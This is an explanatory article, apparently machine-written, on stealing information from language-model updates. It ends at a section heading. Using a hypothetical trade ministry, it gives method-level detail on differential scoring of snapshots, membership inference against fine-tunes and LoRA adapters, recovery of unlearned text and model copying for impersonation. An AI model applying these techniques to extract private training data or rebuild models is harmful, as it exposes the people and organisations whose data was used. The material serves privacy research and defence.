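# Stealing parameters and private knowledge from AI model updates, and using rebuilt models for impersonation and influence

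## What does stealing from a model update mean?

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, and repeats. The result depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Owners revise their models to add recent material, correct errors or remove something, and every revision changes some of these numbers. Stealing from a model update means exploiting that change. Someone who can compare the model before and after may learn what the owner added or removed, recover part of the private text behind the revision, or obtain a copy of the model.

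Much of the vocabulary comes from *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020), which calls each version of a model a snapshot and someone who can query two versions a snapshot attacker. The paper defines a model update as a change in the parameters that comes from training on different data. Methods that edit weights directly have become common since then. The term now has to cover them too, because they also produce an old and a new version of the model.

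### A ministry revises its model

Suppose a trade ministry downloads a public model and trains it further on its own briefing notes, negotiating positions and house style guide. The public model is called the base model, and the further training is called fine-tuning. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which an organisation adapts an off-the-shelf model to its old emails so that an autocomplete tool picks up in-house terms and acronyms. Private domain knowledge is whatever these documents leave in the weights, from unpublished facts to turns of phrase. This knowledge can come out in ordinary use. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists proprietary fine-tuning data among the things that may leak through a model's answers.

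Some months later, the ministry's position on steel tariffs has changed, a senior official has left, and a consultant has withdrawn a confidential report. The ministry has several ways to update the model.

It can fine-tune all the weights again on the newer papers. This is expensive, so many organisations train a LoRA adapter instead (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, give the standard formula. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the method leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, A with d rows and r columns and B with r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d or k. The adapted layer then uses

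W′ = W + AB.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 16, the two thin matrices together have about 131,000 numbers, while W has nearly 17 million. The ministry can keep the adapter as a small separate file and load it on top of the base model.

For the departed official, it might prefer model editing. The most studied editing methods find the layer where the model seems to store a fact, then calculate a small weight change, ΔW, that makes the internal signal for the subject (the official's post, say) produce a new answer. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, compares what each method needs to change one fact. Full fine-tuning needs thousands of examples, LoRA needs hundreds, and the editing method ROME needs one and changes a single matrix.

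The ministry can remove the withdrawn report from its model by unlearning, which means retraining the model without the report or altering it until it no longer reflects the report. Demand for unlearning is steady because European data protection law lets people request the erasure of their personal data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that if copies of the older snapshot survive, on slow-to-update devices or in other people's hands, releasing the cleaned model lets an attacker compare the two, which may make the deleted text easier to find than it was before.

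### How much a revision changes

The weight difference is the newer snapshot's parameters minus the older one's. Researchers often report its size as a fraction of the size of the full weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured this for several openly released model families. In Olmo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) changed the weights by about 15%. Later stages, which train on preferences between answers or on rewards, changed them by about 0.1% or less. Small changes can still matter a great deal, since the preference-training stages shifted the models' output probabilities between 400 and 23,000 times as much as a random change of the same size.

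*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released models before and after each training stage to count how many weights changed. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights stayed effectively the same through reinforcement learning, which the paper uses broadly to include preference training, but only 6% to 15% did so through supervised fine-tuning. Rounding probably explains part of this stability. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot record very small changes. When Shiromani repeated one published preference-training stage at higher precision and then rounded the result to 16 bits, about 48% of the weights became identical to their starting values.

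An attacker can learn something about how a model was updated from the pattern of changes in its weights. A ROME edit alters one matrix and leaves the rest of the file identical, so the location of the change is obvious. A merged LoRA adapter leaves a low-rank change, meaning that a few independent directions account for all of it. Reinforcement learning leaves scattered changes across nearly every layer, which Mukherjee and colleagues found to be almost full-rank. Supervised fine-tuning, the method the ministry used with its papers, alters most of the weights a little. No one can work out a tariff position just from which weights changed, so attacks that extract information need further analysis.

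Because fine-tuning changes the weights so little, the base model is also easy to identify. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned from the same base differ from it by tiny amounts centred on zero, while models from separate training runs differ widely even when their architectures nearly match. The paper measures this with bit distance, the average number of binary digits that differ per stored weight. A cut-off of 4 bits sorted pairs of models into same-family and different-family with 93.5% accuracy. The errors presumably involve closely related models, since two successive releases of Meta's Llama differ by about 4 bits per weight. So if the ministry's fine-tuned file leaked without a label, a stranger could probably still work out which public model to subtract.

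### Three things to steal

The attacker may want the revision information, meaning what can be learned about the change from the update, such as that it concerned steel or that something about a consultant disappeared. They may also want the private data, which is the wording of the papers, or a working copy of the ministry's model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes part of this distinction in its taxonomy of attacks, which separates attacks on the privacy of training data from attacks on the privacy of the model. Revision information is closest to what NIST calls property inference, which means learning general features of the training data without recovering any of it.

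A method can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs a base model and its fine-tuned version over ordinary web text, subtracts one set of output scores from the other, and counts which tokens' scores the fine-tuning raised most often. In a test on a model trained on invented facts about cake baking and about comments in Python code, one cluster of tokens included "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery", and another held words related to code and scripts. These clusters are good revision information, but they contain no sentence from the training documents, and the method does not give anyone a model they did not already have.

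How well this would work on the ministry's model depends on what else was in the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested a related method that compares a model's internal signals before and after fine-tuning. An automated investigator given these comparisons was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than one that could only chat with the models. But mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Diff Mining was less affected by this mixing, and still outperformed the earlier method when there was twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. A ministry that trained only on trade papers would be more exposed than one that mixed in other text.

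Suppose the attacker has downloaded the ministry's adapter and the public base. They immediately have a working copy of the model, but not the papers it was trained on. They can do membership inference fairly well, which means deciding whether a given document was in the training data. Ran and colleagues reached scores of up to 0.775, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The public base improved the attacks because it shows how predictable a text was before the fine-tuning. But membership inference only works on a document the attacker already has, so it could confirm that a leaked memo was in the training data but couldn't recover a memo they had never seen. Extracting documents is harder. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA adaptations resisted data extraction, including those trained without formal privacy protection.

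A copy can also lack the knowledge that made the original worth copying. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of models that companies offer as online services. It distinguishes exact extraction, which recovers parameters, from functional imitation (usually called distillation), which trains a cheaper model on the service's answers. It cites evidence that imitation mostly picks up style and rarely picks up facts or capability. An attacker could therefore get a model that sounds like the ministry's assistant but can't correctly state the ministry's position on steel.

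How useful a stolen update file is may depend on whether the thief can also get the base model. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), an engineering paper on sending only the changed weights between machines during training, notes that a set of changes works only with the version of the model it was computed from. Changes to a secret model are therefore unusable without that model. The ministry started from a public model, so a thief can apply the stolen changes to it and get the ministry's full model.

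### Who can see an update

Security researchers classify attackers by what they can observe. In work on model updates, white-box access means seeing the weights, gray-box access means seeing output probabilities, and black-box access means seeing only the text of answers. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two terms in roughly this way. NIST defines them more broadly. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and its gray-box attacker can have any level of knowledge between white-box and black-box, so results under the same label are not always comparable.

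| Who | What they can hold | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone comparing a published fine-tune with its public base | Both full sets of weights | White-box |
| Users of a shared adapter | The adapter and the base it runs on | White-box |
| Owners of devices that receive model files | Successive files, or only an app's suggestions | White-box if they can open the file, otherwise gray-box or black-box |
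| Participants in joint training | Successive versions of the shared model; a coordinator may see each member's changes | White-box |
| Customers of a hosted model | Answers from the old and new versions | Black-box, sometimes gray-box |

Published fine-tunes are by far the most common case. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in early 2025, 99.64% of all the language models there. Adapters are just as openly available. An adapter is useless without its base model, so its page or metadata normally names the base. Ran and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has both and can inspect every internal value. They cite an earlier count of more than 12,000 LoRA models on Hugging Face by the end of 2023.

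Devices matter because a vendor cannot easily take back a model file once it is on a user's device. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues considered phone keyboards, where the vendor retrains the next-word model on recent typing and ships it to everyone. Any owner who kept the previous version then has two snapshots. In joint training, several organisations, such as hospitals or the trade ministries of an alliance, build one model by exchanging parameter changes so that nobody has to hand over documents. Every participant therefore receives a stream of updates.

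Customers are in the weakest position to steal from an update, and their position has worsened. Some services used to return probabilities along with text. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers used these probabilities to recover one layer of OpenAI production models and to detect when a provider had updated its model, and that providers then restricted the features. A customer also needs the old version to still be running, or needs to have saved its answers to the relevant questions before anyone knew which ones would matter.

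Another difficulty is that customers cannot be sure which model answered. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models gave outputs whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights. If the ministry's assistant starts to answer differently, the cause may be a revision or the hosting company's unannounced switch to a compressed version.

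The usual approach is to compare two snapshots of a model, but one may be enough. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) studies how to identify an edited fact from the edited weights alone. The work is meant as a defence for people who have downloaded a model and suspect tampering, but the same ability would help an attacker who was too late to get the original version.

### Sharing without checks

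Most of these routes run through public sites, where almost nobody checks what a model is, and Youssef and colleagues make this a main part of their argument. On a platform such as Hugging Face, anyone can download a model, change it and upload the result with claims about which base model, data and training method they used. Neither the platform nor a third party verifies these claims. The uploader can even choose a name close to that of the original. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a model advertised as better at summarising news. It may be better, but it may also contain a few edits that push a political view, which users would have no particular reason to look for.

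Youssef and colleagues then rate how vulnerable different groups are. Organisations that build or fine-tune models have the skill to protect themselves, people who run downloaded models are moderately vulnerable, and people who only read the output, often without knowing that a model wrote it, are highly vulnerable. These ratings are judgements in a position paper and are not based on measurements. An obvious objection is that most people use commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, not downloaded models. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations often prefer models they can run themselves, and that what these groups write reaches everyone else. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how many people a tampered model would reach.

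They worry about malicious editors, but the same gap helps a thief. Someone who had rebuilt the ministry's model could upload it as an official release without being checked. Existing tools cover only parts of the problem. Wang and colleagues' bit distance could test whether a model descends from the base its publisher names, but it would not show which documents or edits went in afterwards. Zhou and colleagues mention a scan of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models, but it looked for harmful code that runs when a model loads, so it would have missed a model with altered facts and clean code.

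Youssef and colleagues want platforms to verify that a published model was trained as its publisher describes. They also suggest a softer option, a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits. A badge would do little against impostors, who can make false declarations.

### Two kinds of impersonation model

The phrase "impersonation model" can mean two things, and much confusion follows from running them together.

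Stealing can mean copying another model. *SoK* (2025), a review of watermarks for language models, describes how attackers usually do this. They send a set of task-specific prompts to a hosted model, collect the answers, and fine-tune a local model on the pairs. The possible uses it lists include reselling the service cheaply, searching the copy for weaknesses, and spreading disinformation. The natural test of such a copy is fidelity. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how to design and evaluate model stealing, defines fidelity as the similarity between the copy's predictions and the target's.

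It can also mean an imitation of a person or institution, such as a model that writes like the trade minister or answers journalists as the press office would. The imitation succeeds if people who know the minister, or members of the public who don't, take its output as genuine, whether or not it agrees with another model's output.

A high-fidelity copy of the ministry's internal assistant might write nothing like the minister, because the assistant doesn't either. An attacker can also build a passable imitation of the minister from speeches and interviews, without stealing anything. But copying a model is a form of impersonation when the model is an assistant the public uses. If citizens are used to asking the ministry's chatbot questions, a copy of the chatbot is an imitation of the ministry.

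### From an update to an influence operation

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert attempt to shift what a chosen audience believes or does. To get there from a model update, an attacker would have to pass through several steps. Researchers have studied the steps separately, and there seems to be no published case or experiment that joins them all. Each rests on its own assumption:

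1. From update to recovered content. The attacker needs both snapshots or a good substitute, and some way to tell the interesting part of the change from everything else. The conditions can be demanding. The white-box attack on edited models by Sun and colleagues assumes someone who has the weights before and after, knows which editing algorithm the owner used, and has a list of candidate subjects and questions that includes the true ones. For the ministry's officials such a list is easy to draw up. For its code-named projects it is not.
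2. From recovered content to a rebuilt model. The content has to be plentiful and correct, or the attacker has to be able to sort the correct parts from the wrong guesses. A model trained on a mixture of the two will reproduce both in the same fluent prose.
3. From a rebuilt model to a convincing impersonation. The stolen material has to make the imitation better than one built from public documents. This is easy to overlook, since an impressive imitation may owe nothing to the theft.
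4. From impersonation to influence. The output has to reach people, they have to believe it comes from the ministry, and it has to change what they think or do.

If each assumption held half the time, independently of the others, all four would hold one time in sixteen. This calculation is too simple because some attackers can skip steps. An attacker who downloads a published fine-tune doesn't need to rebuild anything and starts at the third step. Someone who only wants to embarrass the ministry could stop after the first step and publicly reveal that it deleted a consultant's report.

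## What do the answers of two versions reveal?

An attacker can learn about an update without seeing any weights. In a snapshot attack, they give the same text to the old and new versions of a model and compare the probabilities each version assigns to the next token. Training on a sentence raises the probability the model assigns to it, so if a sentence is much more likely under the new version than under the old one, the owner probably trained on it or on something similar.

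### Scoring a sentence with two models

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues turn this comparison into a number, the differential score. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the old version gives to each token of a sentence after reading the tokens before it, and let p′₁, p′₂ and so on be those of the new version. Then

differential score = (p′₁ − p₁) + (p′₂ − p₂) + … + (p′ₙ − pₙ).

No token can add more than 1, so a five-token sentence scores at most 5. The relative differential score divides each difference by the old probability before adding:

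relative score = (p′₁ − p₁)/p₁ + (p′₂ − p₂)/p₂ + … + (p′ₙ − pₙ)/pₙ.

Suppose the trade ministry has trained its model on notes about a failed negotiation, and the attacker tries the phrase "quota talks collapsed", in which each word is one token.

| Token | Old version | New version | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quota | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| talks | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 15 |
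| collapsed | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Total | | | 0.91 | 28 |

The new version is still unlikely to write this phrase unprompted. The probability that it picks all three tokens in a row is 0.02 × 0.32 × 0.65, or about 1 in 240, so someone who reads only its output would see many ordinary phrases first. Comparing the two versions reveals the phrase, because the old version's probability of writing it was 1 in 100,000.

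Two models that start training from different random values give slightly different outputs even when they learn from the same data, and the relative score is less sensitive to this noise. But a token with a near-zero probability in the old version can dominate the total. A rise in probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 adds 99 to the score, although the token remains very unlikely.

### Searching without a candidate

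So far the attacker has had to guess the phrase. To find unknown phrases, they would like to know each one's differential rank, which is the number of sequences of the same length with a higher score. The most exposed sequence has rank 0. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens there are 10²⁰ possible five-token sequences, far too many to check, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues use beam search, a standard shortcut:

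1. Score every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word.
2. Extend each surviving sequence by every token in the vocabulary, and add the new token's score to the running total.
3. Keep the sequences with the highest totals and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sequences are long enough.

They halve the number of sequences they keep at each step of the search, so a 10,000-token vocabulary leaves 5,000 two-token candidates and 2,500 three-token ones. For real text, they also divide the first tokens into groups and search each group separately, because the best results tend to share their opening words.

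The search can miss a phrase whose first word gains little. In the example, "quota" gained only 0.01. If enough other first words gained more, the search would drop "quota" before reaching the two words that make the phrase stand out.

### What the first experiments recovered

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the attack on models trained on 900,000 tokens of newspaper text, 20 million tokens of Reddit comments and 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Most of the models were recurrent networks, an older design, and one was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. The researchers added made-up five-word phrases, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", to the new version's training data and checked whether the search could find them.

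Comparing the answers of the two versions could usually reveal a planted phrase. Five copies of a phrase made of rare words, amid 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, produced a differential score of 2.83 in the recurrent network and 3.22 in the transformer. Phrases that mixed common and rare words were harder to find, scoring 0.23 and 0.39 at the same frequency. They passed 3 only when the researchers planted 50 copies.

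A more realistic test added messages from an internet discussion group about Middle East politics to the Reddit data. The messages contained the phrase "Turkey searched an American plane", which never appeared in the Reddit comments, six times. When the attacker supplied the word "Turkey" and compared both versions, the phrase was the second most likely result. When the attacker searched the new version alone, the phrase was not among the top 10,000 results, and it reached the top 100 only with the prompt "Turkey searched an". It is unclear how small a part of the training data the messages were, because the paper gives their size as 25,000 tokens in one place and about 430,000 in another.

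The attacker's background knowledge mattered a lot. Without a prompt, even the two-version search missed the Turkey phrase, although the phrase's score would have put it near the top of the results. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which occurred twice, ranked near the top only after the attacker supplied the first five of its six words. Common words like "the" especially hinder the search, because both versions already expect them and they add almost nothing to the score.

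The open-ended search also returned phrases that were not in the messages. "Center for Policy Research", which appeared 93 times, mostly in email signatures, got the highest relative score. But "Arab governments invaded Turkey", which never appeared, scored slightly higher than "Little resistance was offered", which appeared 12 times. An attacker who ran this search on the ministry's model would get real phrases mixed with plausible invented ones, and could not separate them by score.

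Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*. A model that starts to favour phrases about the Middle East after training on messages about the region may simply have adapted to a new topic, which isn't necessarily a breach of anyone's privacy. This seems right for the invented phrases but less convincing for the Turkey phrase, which the search recovered word for word.

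How much an update reveals also depends on how the owner makes it. When the researchers trained a new model from scratch on Reddit data and the messages together, "Center for Policy Research" had a relative score of about 100. When they continued training the old model on the messages alone, as the ministry does when it fine-tunes, the score was 277. The attacker also does best when comparing consecutive versions. In one test, a further round of training on public data cut a planted phrase's differential score from 3.27 to 0.26.

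All of these models are tiny by current standards. Researchers have since compared versions of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, but mostly without an open-ended search. Instead, they give the attacker a document and ask whether the owner trained on it, or give the beginning of a text and ask for the rest. Diff Mining does run an open-ended comparison on recent models, but it recovers topics, not sentences. So there is good evidence that two versions of a modern model reveal more than one version does, but much weaker evidence that an attacker with no background knowledge could use them to extract whole sentences.

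### Was this document in the update?

An older version also helps with membership inference, because comparing two versions can reveal what neither reveals alone. For example, if 100 people have an average salary of 50 and the average rises to 51 when one more person joins, the newcomer earns 101 × 51 − 100 × 50 = 151.

Jagielski and colleagues found a similar effect in models, which are more complicated than averages. Their attacks compute a membership score for a record under each version, then take the difference or the ratio of the two scores. On a simple classifier trained on 1,000 pictures of clothing and updated with 10 more, the best attack that used only the new version identified the added pictures with 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Using both versions raised accuracy to 79%. Accuracy fell to 70% when the update contained 320 pictures, because each one had less influence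 on the model. The effect was smaller on a language model that classified film reviews, where comparing versions raised accuracy from about 50% to 63%.

These gains depend on seeing each version's confidence. Jagielski and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that an attacker who learns only whether each version classified a record correctly gains nothing from the old version. This suggests that returning only text gives a service some protection, although a customer who can ask the same question many times could estimate probabilities from how often each answer comes back.

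A series of updates can also reveal when a record entered the training data. Across eight successive updates to an image classifier, an attack that compared each version with the previous one correctly identified whether a picture was in an update, and in which one, 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. The date a record was added may show when a hospital's patient fell ill, or when officials at the ministry started work on a new position.

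Updates on unfamiliar material leak more information. In one test, as the researchers gradually replaced the kinds of image in the update with very different ones, the attack's accuracy rose from 56% to 69%. When the replacements resembled the old images, accuracy fell. A model has to change more to learn something unlike its earlier data, and it tends to fit the particular new examples more closely.

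#### The public base as the old version

An attacker who never saw an earlier version of the ministry's model can use the public base model instead. Ran and colleagues tested this in LoRA-Leak. They subtracted a text's membership score under the base model from its score under the fine-tuned model to account for how predictable the text was before fine-tuning.

They measure success with AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of training documents that an attack correctly flags against the share of other documents that it wrongly flags, as the attacker loosens the threshold. AUC also equals the probability that the attack gives a random training document a higher score than a random document from outside the training data.

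The highest AUC, 0.775, came from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuned on 8,000 medical exam questions. The same attack without the base model reached 0.689. On news articles and chatbot conversations, using the base model improved the best score by only about 0.03. Ran and colleagues call their setting conservative because they trained for only three passes over the data, roughly as many as a sensible developer would use to get good performance on new text. With ten passes, the model overfits (learns its training examples too closely), and the AUC can approach 1.

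*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) found a larger benefit for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Using the version from before fine-tuning raised the average AUC from 0.609 to 0.902 on one model and from 0.638 to 0.942 on another.

#### How many accusations would be right?

AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false alarms to be useful. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, show how much this average can hide. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The developer had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order, without the inserted documents. This gave the researchers a nearly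 perfect old version for comparison, which no real attacker would have.

For documents that the model saw once, this comparison reached an AUC of 0.767, almost the same as LoRA-Leak's best. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of outside documents, the attack caught just 3.8% of those in the training data. The best refined variant, which used a separate threshold for each type of text, caught 31.4%.

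Suppose an attacker has 1,000 leaked memos and the ministry trained its model on 100 of them. At a catch rate of 3.8% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the attack would flag about 13 memos, and about nine of those would not have been used in training.

Fine-tuning should leave a stronger trace, since the model sees a small set of documents several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this, using only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Training on a document changes little where the model already predicts the right token, but where the model is wrong, training raises that token's probability, often without making it the top guess. The attack compares the right token's probability in the fine-tuned and base models at each of these positions,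 then divides the sum of the rises by the sum of the falls. A high ratio suggests that the document was in the training data.

On Llama 2 with a LoRA adapter trained on news articles, this method reached an AUC of 0.961 and identified 46.7% of training documents at a 1% false alarm rate. At these rates, it would correctly flag about 47 of the 1,000 memos as training documents and wrongly flag nine.

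The choice of fine-tuning method made an even bigger difference. On another news dataset, the attack detected 99.0% of training documents when the developers fine-tuned all of Llama 2's weights and 17.6% when they used LoRA. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%. The ministry would therefore expose its papers much less by training a LoRA adapter. However, Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration, and larger models with adapters leaked more than smaller ones.

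Banaei and colleagues' experiment also strengthens the objection about topics. After the update, the model gave higher probability to research papers it had never seen, because it had trained on other research papers. Their average gain was larger than the extra gain an inserted paper got from being in the training data. A rise in probability is therefore poor evidence that a document was in the training data, unless the attacker can compare it with the rise for similar documents that the owner definitely did not use.

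It is much easier to show that an owner trained a model on a collection than on a single document. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 documents, 13 matched outsiders and the nearly perfect reference give an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection at the usual 5% significance level. With only the public version from before that training stage, which is closer to what the ministry's attacker would have, the test needs 87 pairs. Repetition also helps, as the attack caught most individual papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. An attacker may therefore be able to tell whether the ministry trained on the consultant's files, even when they can't tell whether it trained on one particular memo.

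### Getting deleted text back

When an owner deletes data, the attacker reverses the comparison, because the old version contains information that the new one lacks. Any output that is less probable in the new version is a clue to what the owner removed.

Researchers call retraining without the unwanted data exact unlearning, and often treat it as the gold standard because the new version carries no trace of the deleted text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, show that it can still help an attacker who kept the old version. Their method generates text one token at a time and scores each candidate as

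log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities before and after the deletion. If w is 1, the formula gives back the old version. If w is greater than 1, it goes beyond the old version, further in the direction that the deletion reversed.

Suppose the consultant's report contained advice that the ministry withdraw from the talks, and the attacker asks both versions to continue "The consultant advised the ministry to". The old version gives "wait" a probability of 0.35 and "withdraw" 0.20, so an attacker using it alone would pick "wait". After the deletion, "wait" rises to 0.40 and "withdraw" drops to 0.05. With w set to 2, the formula scores each word as the square of its old probability divided by its new one. "Wait" gets 0.35² / 0.40, or about 0.31, and "withdraw" gets 0.20² / 0.05, or 0.80. The attacker now picks "withdraw", the right word,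 because its drop in probability after the deletion shows that the old version's prediction depended on the report.

Dividing by a tiny probability from the new version can give an absurd word a high score. The method therefore considers only words whose probability under the old version was at least one hundred-thousandth that of its top choice.

Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. They fine-tuned each model on a full dataset, then fine-tuned the public base model again with a tenth of the data removed. This counts as retraining "from scratch" for the private data, but it does not repeat the base model's original training. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage, or the question from each deleted question-and-answer pair, and had to produce the rest.

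They also built a more worrying test from 1,000 simulated medical records, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in a standard clinical format. They deleted 100 records and assumed the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The table shows how often each approach recovered the missing text in full.

| Deleted text | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
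|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biographies of invented authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biographies of invented authors, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers, Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Simulated medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Adding the new version helped in every case, and it more than doubled the success rate for news and biology papers on Phi-1.5. But much of what attackers recovered was available from the old version alone. In the medical test, an attacker with only the old version recovered 14 of the 100 deleted records, and access to the new version as well let them recover seven more.

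The benefit is greatest when the old version has partly memorised its data. It shrinks when the memorisation is very thorough, because the model can then reproduce the text on its own. Wu and colleagues argue that partial memorisation is normal, since developers try to avoid overfitting. A real attacker might do somewhat worse than the table suggests, because the best value of w varies between models and depends on how long the owner trained, and an attacker can't check different values against the deleted text as the researchers could.

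This attack was less successful against unlearning methods that only alter the existing model. On the invented biographies with Phi-1.5, exact unlearning raised the attacker's success from 7.0% to 12.0%, while gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the deleted text less likely, raised it only to 7.3%. This is a weak argument for gradient ascent, because the method also badly damaged the model's performance on the data that was supposed to stay, and that damage obscured the difference the attacker wanted to measure.

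The main constraint on comparing two versions is access to the old one, especially for customers of a hosted model. Even customers who saved the old version's token probabilities have them only for the sentences they tried at the time.

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar attack on an image model, in which the old and new versions together allowed better reconstructions of deleted images than the old version alone.

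### Finding out what kind of data disappeared

An attacker may care more about the subject of the deleted text than the text itself. For example, a competitor might find it informative that a company removed everything about one product from its model. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to identify a deleted category from the new version alone. They argue that attacks that need both versions are often unrealistic because owners normally overwrite the old one.

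The experiments use image classifiers that sort pictures into ten classes, such as digits or types of clothing. In one attack, the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it to make the model as confident as possible that it belongs to a given class. The result still looks like noise to a person. Confidence becomes high for classes that remain in the model but usually stalls at a lower level for a deleted class, which reveals that the class is missing.

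When one class was missing, the attack had an average success rate of about 98% with full access to the weights and about 77% with access only to output probabilities. However, the paper counts each of the ten classes as a separate right or wrong answer, so always answering that nothing was deleted would be right about nine classes and score 90%. The attack on outputs did worse than that. When three classes were missing, the same answer would score 70%, while the attack on outputs scored about 75% and the attack on weights about 90%. The attack on weights therefore clearly recovers some information about which classes were deleted, but the evidence that the attack on outputs does so is weak.

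It isn't obvious how this would carry over to the ministry's model. An attacker can go through a classifier's fixed list of classes one at a time, but a language model has no such list of subjects. The attacker could write one, with entries for steel, fisheries, each official and each known consultant, though Zheng and colleagues did not test anything like this.

### Should anyone still ask for erasure?

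Removing data from a model can make that data easier to find. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces this problem to what exact unlearning guarantees, which is only that the new model is the one the owner would have had without the deleted data. The guarantee doesn't limit what someone can learn by comparing the new model with an earlier one.

Whether deletion protects the consultant who wants her report out of the ministry's model depends on who has the old version. People who see only the new version can recover almost nothing, so deletion protects her from them. People who have only the old version can recover as much as before, and people who have both can recover more. If the old version never left the ministry's servers, she has little reason to hesitate. If the ministry published it, her request still protects her from anyone who first gets the model after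 the deletion, but it also helps anyone who kept the old version and is looking for her report.

Refusing to delete the report would not solve this, since the old version leaks by itself. Waiting to delete it along with many others would not help much either, because Wu and colleagues found that the amount of deleted text made little difference to the attack. What the attacker knows about her probably matters more. The attacks in these experiments began with half a passage, a question or a patient's details, so the danger is greatest for someone the attacker has already singled out.

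The ministry also has to protect its stored copy of the report. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that most unlearning methods use the data they are meant to remove, so an institution has to keep the data after the person has asked for its deletion. Until the unlearning is finished, an ordinary break-in could expose the report without any attack on the model. The paper proposes a method that would let the institution delete its copy at once.

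Deleting some people's data from a model can also weaken the privacy of people whose data remains. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that membership inference on the remaining data became more accurate after other data was deleted. Using both versions of the model improved accuracy by up to another 12%. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also reports new risks for the remaining data when an attacker can compare output probabilities before and after unlearning.

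Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks that are safe when nobody deletes anything, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions. A published median roughly illustrates how this could happen. If an attacker adds invented high salaries and then deletes them one at a time, the median steps down through other people's real salaries. Cohen and colleagues chose their tasks to prove a point about definitions of secure deletion, and their result does not show that a language model would leak this way. They propose a stricter definition that also protects people whose data remains, and show that some basic functions, including sums and statistical learning, can satisfy it.

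## How can an edited fact be read from changed weights?

An attacker who compares the answers of two versions of a model has to guess which questions to ask. If the owner edited the model and the attacker has both sets of weights, matrix algebra can replace much of the guessing. The popular editing methods calculate the weight change from a formula that uses the model's internal representation of the edited fact's subject, so the change carries a trace of that subject.

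### How the editing methods work

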